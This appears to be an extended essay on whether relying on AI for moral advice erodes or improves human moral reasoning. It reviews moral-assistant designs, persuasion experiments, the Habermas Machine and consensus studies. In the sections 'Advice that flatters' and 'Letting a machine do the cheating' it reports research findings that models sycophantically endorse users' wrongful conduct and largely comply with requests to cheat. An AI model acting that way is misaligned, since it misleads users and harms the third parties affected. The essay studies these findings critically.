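Whether machines make accountability worse in practice is partly an empirical question. Researchers could compare how often people get an explanation or a correction after a machine-assisted decision and after an ordinary one. The human record is not impressive. Leo XIV seems to see that human control isn't enough. He said in a speech that people already know many of the right principles, and that the most urgent need may be for institutions that can examine decisions, allow challenges and provide remedies. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who attended, fully endorses this and the speech's other main points in *Report from the Vatican*.

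### What people already take on trust

People have always taken much of their morality from others. A person can believe theft is wrong without ever having worked out why, and behave at funerals as their grandparents did. Hospitals ask ethics committees what to do. *A plea for moral deference* rejects the consensus that there is something wrong with relying on others in this way. If such reliance did great harm, the harm should be visible by now.

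However, Owen's existing authorities disagree with one another. If his union calls a strike, his priest, his manager and his daughter may each give him a different opinion, and he has to think to choose between them. If everyone used the same adviser, he would have less reason to think. Lange argues that the usual objections to deference apply more strongly to AI because its workings are opaque, its authority reinforces itself, and it gives few signs when it is failing.

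A stronger reply to Hills and Vallor is that moral skill matters less than the people whom good advice would save from harm. A surgeon who refuses a better instrument to keep up her skills is using her patients for practice. But moral skill also protects people when the machine fails. The choice is therefore partly between people who need help now and people who may need it later.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, because constant use of the autopilot could weaken their skills. Owen could adopt a similar compromise, deciding smaller matters himself and consulting the machine before doing anything that might seriously hurt someone.

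Defenders of deference can also say that it frees attention for better moral work. A nurse who no longer has to worry about whether the holiday rota is fair can spend the time with a frightened patient. This seems right for rotas, but it is more doubtful if the machine also tells her which patients are frightened, because she may have learned what to say to them by learning to notice their fear. She may also get no extra time with patients if the hospital responds by cutting a nursing job.

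### One person's loss and everyone's

The losses of understanding, moral worth and fitting emotions are Owen's own, and they don't prevent moral progress in the broad sense. He has a truer belief than before and behaves better, and the animals benefit as much as if he had studied the subject himself. Only his concern for them may lag behind. The losses are more serious for anyone who holds that real moral progress has to use or improve people's own moral powers, because a country of people like Owen would have used those powers mainly once, in deciding whom to trust.

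Other losses appear only when most people defer. If one passenger in a car forgets how to read a map, the others can still tell when the navigation system is sending them the wrong way, but if they all forget, nobody can. A society in which hardly anyone understood its moral rules would likewise struggle to notice the adviser's mistakes, or to supply the kind of evidence that Carmita Wood and the other women at Cornell produced by comparing their experiences. The passivity Danaher describes would add to the problem by making people less likely to organize boycotts.

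This would be a loss even if the machine's moral advice were perfect. If the advice were right 95% of the time, relying on it could also stop progress on the remaining 5%, because everyone would share the same mistakes and few people would be able to find them. A society could avoid this without making everyone a philosopher. The campaign against the slave trade began with a few people who understood why the trade was wrong, though they needed a public that could follow their reasons.

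Children learn much of their morality by asking their parents why, so whether the next generation can follow such reasons depends partly on people like Owen. When his daughter asks why there is no bacon any more, he can repeat the rule or hand her the phone, but he can't explain what is wrong with eating a pig.

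## Can AI help people to reason better about morality?

Owen could answer his daughter if the machine had helped him think about the pigs instead of just telling him to stop eating them. Philosophers have proposed several kinds of artificial moral assistant, which differ mainly in how much of the thinking they leave to the user.

### Verdicts, principles and questions

Suppose Owen asks an AI assistant whether to lend his brother money for the third time, and it weighs everything up and tells him no. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* objects to assistants giving such verdicts because moral theories disagree about what people should do, so the designers would have to choose a theory for him. He would also lose practice at making such decisions.

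In "The Artificial Moral Advisor" (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an assistant that applies the user's own principles. Owen might tell it that family comes first and that he mustn't risk his daughter's savings, and it would find the answer that best fits those principles. It would have more information than he does, and it wouldn't overlook a principle because his brother was crying. *AI as IA* (2025), on using AI to augment human intellect, points out that such proposals also involve monitoring users, for instance to warn them that they may be too tired to reason well.

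*Beyond Ethical Alignment* warns that this assistant could become an echo chamber. If Owen believed that wives should obey their husbands, the assistant would help him apply that belief more consistently. Giubilini and Savulescu would rule out some principles, but someone has to decide which, and that is a moral judgment of the kind the design was supposed to avoid. The objection is slightly too strong, because applying principles can expose conflicts between them. Owen may not have noticed that his two principles conflict until he sees them applied to the loan. But he will learn this only if the assistant reports the conflict instead of quietly resolving it.

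In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant that would mainly ask questions. It might ask Owen what happened to the last two loans, whether he would lend to a friend with the same record, and whether he wants to say yes only to avoid a row. He would then decide for himself. This approach comes closest to giving him what Hills calls moral understanding, because he has to come up with the reasons and test them.

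According to *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Lara and Deckers never specify what patterns of reasoning their assistant should follow. This matters because questions can steer people as effectively as answers. An assistant that asked about the unpaid loans but not about the brother's sick child would steer the user towards refusing. Questioning can also be unkind. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compared several personas for moral assistants and found that the Socratic one was good at reasoning but poorly attuned to emotions. It recommends a gentler persona by default, with Socratic questioning when users ask to explore their values and none when somebody may be in danger.

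### A benchmark for moral assistants

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* also tested whether language models can do the reasoning that such an assistant would need. Its benchmark, AMAeval, divides this reasoning into two steps. In one example, a doctor has a terminally ill patient who wants help to die. The model first has to turn an abstract value, such as the sanctity of life, into a rule for this situation. This step is abduction, which here means working backwards from a value to a rule that would honor it. The model then has to judge whether a particular action, such as helping the patient die, follows the rule. This step is deduction, since the rule and the action together settle the answer.

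Models had to write their own reasoning and also grade reasoning that GPT-4o models had written and people had marked. The 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had the highest overall score, 62.19 out of 100, just ahead of a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 61.94. All the models were worse at abduction. When they wrote their own reasoning, the best scored 98% on deduction and 80% on abduction. This is a worrying weakness in a moral assistant, because people can often agree that loyalty matters and still not know what it requires of them.

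These scores are less informative than they look. A smaller model marked the models' reasoning, and in testing it was right only about 75% of the time, so a score of 98% may partly reflect its mistakes. The test covered only open models that weren't trained to reason at length before answering, so it provides little evidence about the leading models of 2026. It also involved no users, so it didn't measure whether people reason better after talking to such an assistant.

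### Changing people's moral views

Several experiments have tested people, though mostly to see whether an AI could change their minds. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which judges acts by moral rules, and the other from utilitarianism.

To measure people's views, they used 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them, the harm produces a greater good, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten it doesn't, so both theories reject the harm. Suppose a woman rejects the harm in 90% of the dilemmas where the theories agree and 60% of those where they conflict. Her utilitarian score is the difference, 0.3, which measures how much a good outcome sways her. Her deontological score is her rate of rejection in the conflict dilemmas divided by one minus her utilitarian score, or 0.6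 ÷ 0.7, which is about 0.86. Calculating the scores separately allows a person's utilitarian score to rise without lowering their deontological score.

In the first study, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone, discussed each of them with one of the two models a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. Each model raised people's scores for its own theory and left their scores for the other theory roughly unchanged. The table shows the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

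| | Just after the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| **Deontological score** | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| **Utilitarian score** | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that people internalized the arguments. That may be true, but the participants faced the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may simply have remembered their last answers. New dilemmas would have been a better test of whether their outlook had changed.

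The second study, with 274 Americans, added a group that used no AI. Compared with this group, people who talked to the deontological model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontology, and those who talked to the utilitarian model scored 0.67 higher on utilitarianism. Everyone then rated 11 new policies, including abortion rights, compulsory organ donation and harsher interrogation of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological model made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 by making them more deontological, whereas the utilitarian model had no such effect on any of them.

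The evidence about policy is weaker than the evidence about dilemmas. The researchers measured opinions on the policies only once, and the reductions are indirect effects. They calculated these by multiplying the model's effect on people's deontological scores by the link between those scores and opposition to the policy. But that link may have existed beforehand. A devout Catholic may score high on deontology and oppose abortion because of her religion, and raising someone else's score wouldn't make that person Catholic. A difference between the groups' average ratings would be more convincing.

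This looks like persuasion. The same method moved people towards whichever theory the researchers had put into the model, so the shift alone isn't evidence that people were getting closer to the truth. Some participants may have come to understand a theory better, but nobody tested whether they could explain it or spot its weaknesses.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked fifty-three participants in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the chatbot argued for strictness, and was 4.7 two weeks later. After it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two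 weeks later. Ratings hardly changed after neutral conversations.

Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so the drift could be mistaken for the chatbot's influence. Teng and colleagues say that further analysis ruled this out. They also say that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, and their evidence is that participants found both chatbots equally likable and convincing. But people can notice that a chatbot is trying to influence them and still like it.

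Poor advice can be persuasive. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people considered moral dilemmas after seeing answers that went against accepted norms. An AI that explained its answers swayed them about as much as a human majority did. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice influenced people even without an argument. It concludes that people are receptive because the dilemmas are difficult, not because the chatbot argues well. If so, offering reasons isn't enough to make an assistant Socratic, because some users will take the answer and ignore the reasons.

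### Advice that flatters

People who ask for advice about a quarrel usually describe it from their own side. Friends may point this out, but AI models often don't. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed what the writer had done 51% of the time.

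The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the one at fault in a dispute and read either a reply that approved of their behavior or one that didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight rounds with a model that flattered them or one that didn't. Those who were flattered rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and about half a point lower on willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person, 50% of flattered participants apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

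People nonetheless trusted the flattering models more and were 13% more willing to return to them, so a developer that trains its models on users' ratings may make them more flattering. Giubilini and Savulescu's assistant would at least hold Owen to principles he had stated in advance, while a flattering model lets him adjust them to fit what he has just done.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people worse and how much from criticism making them better. Neutral replies were left out partly because people tended to read them as approval. In the imagined disputes, most outsiders thought the person was wrong, so becoming surer of being right was probably a mistake. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, so some of those 800 people may not have owed an apology.

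The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. An adviser that brings up the other side gives the user something to reason with, even if its own opinion is no better than the user's. However, Cheng and colleagues measured the effects right after the advice, and an intention to apologize can fade within days.

### Letting a machine do the cheating

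AI can also change how people behave without changing what they believe. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people roll a die ten times in private and paid them between 1 and 6 cents for each roll reported. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had to leave the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways.

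| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules for the machine | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train it on | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were much the same in a second study of 801 people, where about half chose to delegate. The dial let people profit from a lie without having to state it, though hardly anyone can have thought this made lying acceptable. The comparison is imperfect because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating, and someone who turned the dial one notch may not have intended a specific false report. But people also cheated more when they wrote explicit rules, which made the intended reports clear.

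When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked other people to. But about half of the human agents refused when asked to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing, whereas GPT-4 and three other models of the time overwhelmingly complied. Köbis and colleagues found that specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Dishonest employers have always needed someone willing to do the work, and a refusal sometimes makes them reconsider.

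Delegation doesn't always have this effect. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports an experiment in which people cooperated more when they acted through artificial agents, in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avert a shared loss. This may be because someone who chooses a strategy in advance can't withdraw it in a moment of irritation. In both experiments the way people delegated changed what they did, but neither is evidence that they reasoned better.

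### A machine that drafts agreements

The systems described so far advise one person at a time. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, works with groups that disagree. It follows roughly these steps:

1. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible statements for the group.
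3. Another predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election among them.
4. The group ranks the leading drafts and privately criticizes the winner.
5. The machine revises the statement in light of the criticisms, and the group ranks the new versions.

How the machine counts the simulated votes is a moral choice, because even an impartial mediator needs a view about what a lone dissenter is owed. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier version that tried several formulas. Suppose three people would rate one statement 7, 7 and 1 and another 5, 4 and 4. A formula that adds up the ratings picks the first statement, by 15 points to 13. A formula that considers only the unhappiest person picks the second, because its lowest rating is 4 rather than 1.

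Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the machine with 5,734 people in Britain. In one experiment, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were members of the public with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals. In the main experiments, agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. The machine's revised statements gave minority opinions somewhat more weight than their share of the group.

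It also ran a small online citizens' assembly, in which 200 people chosen to represent the British population met for three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change.

These results mainly show agreement. Separate groups moved in the same direction on some issues, which is encouraging, and the researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements caused the shift. But participants heard no expert testimony and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group that started with a false belief about prisons could have united around it. People can also agree on a morally inadequate compromise. A skilled mediator might well have drafted the one the Commons reached in 1792, to abolish the slave trade only gradually.

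Participants in a comparison group rated one another's written opinions without mediation, and their agreement didn't increase. But they never talked to each other, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine does better than conversation. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a good mediator of any kind.

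### Deliberation without citizens

Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call the process "deliberation without citizens" because participants write to a machine and never have to answer one another. They add that it was wrong to present agreement as Habermas's goal for discussion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related objection that a system designed to maximize consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views by communicating.

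This criticism is most damaging if moral progress comes from the discussion itself. Someone can approve a paragraph about asylum without having to explain his view to a refugee. But some people say more in private than they would in front of a confident lawyer, and their views still reach the others through the statement. The machine could also prepare people for a discussion they then hold themselves.

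Oleart and Palomo Hernández would rather have trade unions, parties and social movements contest decisions, which is close to Anderson's idea of contention. They also describe a 2023 European citizens' panel where the organizers used an image generator to picture the people a policy was meant to help. Several pictures showed women of color, but few were on the panel itself, and inviting more of them would have been more useful than generating pictures.

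*Habermolt* (2026) goes further than the Habermas Machine and proposes that AI representatives deliberate in people's place, because having to read, write and come back as a discussion develops still limits how many people can take part. An experiment by Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, suggests a problem with this. Shao replaced the members of 100 human groups with AI agents that started from the same answers to the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. In the fairest comparisons, the AI groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups by at least 34 percentage points, but their consensus did not indicate whether their answer was right. AI representatives might similarly report a settlement that the people they represent would never have reached.

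Trials in which AI helps people talk to one another have had modest results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups dividing money between charities felt about equally satisfied and equally heard with or without an AI facilitator. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 414 people chose between candidates, one of whom was the best on the evidence. An AI that addressed the whole group was best at bringing out the facts in that candidate's favor. This is some evidence of better reasoning, because the task had a right answer, but people in these groups didn't clearly share more specific facts than people whose AI addressed them one at a time.

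*Agora* (2026) treats finding agreement as a skill that people can practice. In a randomized experiment with 44 students, those who used the full version of its AI tool reported considering other perspectives more, and the compromises they wrote acknowledged those perspectives better. The study was small and relied partly on self-reports, but it also examined the students' writing.

### Do people's opinions become more alike?

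If millions of people consult the same few models, their moral opinions could converge even if nobody intends it. Direct evidence of this is still limited, though *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) comes fairly close. In the study, people and AI agents played repeated games in which they described things to one another, with different proportions of agents. A few agents helped the people settle on shared descriptions of their own. With a more even mixture, agreement became less stable. When agents were in the large majority, agreement returned, but the shared descriptions came mostly from the agents. People at first resisted phrases that sounded like AI, then adopted them as they became normal.

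Changes in how people describe things may not extend to their moral judgments, since a person may give up a favorite word much more easily than a belief about abortion. In the persuasion experiments, the two models that Lyu and colleagues built pushed people apart, which suggests that a country with several popular AI advisers of different outlooks might keep its disagreements or even sharpen them. With one dominant adviser, or several that had learned the same outlook, the same influence would push everyone the same way, and this could happen even if each person were free to argue with the machine.

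Growing agreement about morality can be good, as it was when people came to agree that slavery was wrong. To tell whether a new agreement is an improvement, researchers would have to know how people reached it and whether they would still notice a good objection.

### What an experiment would have to measure

A change of mind can't show better reasoning by itself, because a good argument and a clever trick can both produce one. A better test would give people sound and flawed arguments on several moral questions and see whether they could tell the difference. Suppose two advisers had these effects:

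| | Accept sound arguments | Accept flawed arguments |
|---|---|---|
| **Before any advice** | 60% | 40% |
| **After the first adviser** | 80% | 60% |
| **After the second adviser** | 70% | 20% |

The first adviser has made people easier to persuade but left the gap between the columns at 20 points, while the second has widened it to 50. Researchers could run this test without settling the disputed moral questions by using flaws that people on both sides would recognize, such as a false statistic or a principle that the speaker drops when it becomes inconvenient.

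People's moral reasoning should be tested weeks after they use the AI, on new cases and without its help. Some of the tasks could come from Hills's six abilities, such as explaining a conclusion in one's own words and applying the reasons to a different case. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) has a useful design, in which people prepare for a group discussion by answering an AI's questions, by reflecting without help or by watching an irrelevant video. The group that reflects alone is important because an hour of thinking might help people whether or not an AI prompts it. It would be a harder test to compare the AI group with people who talked to a sensible friend.

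Better reasoning alone would not show moral improvement, as the ethics professors' dinners suggest. Researchers would also have to look at what people did, preferably when doing the right thing required a sacrifice and they didn't know anyone was checking. Six months later, Cheng and colleagues could have asked the other person in each quarrel whether they had received an apology and whether it was for the right thing.

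Owen's brother would be a useful witness of this kind. He may be angry if Owen refuses him the loan after an hour of good questions, but he can probably tell whether Owen has thought about him or is repeating something he read on his phone.
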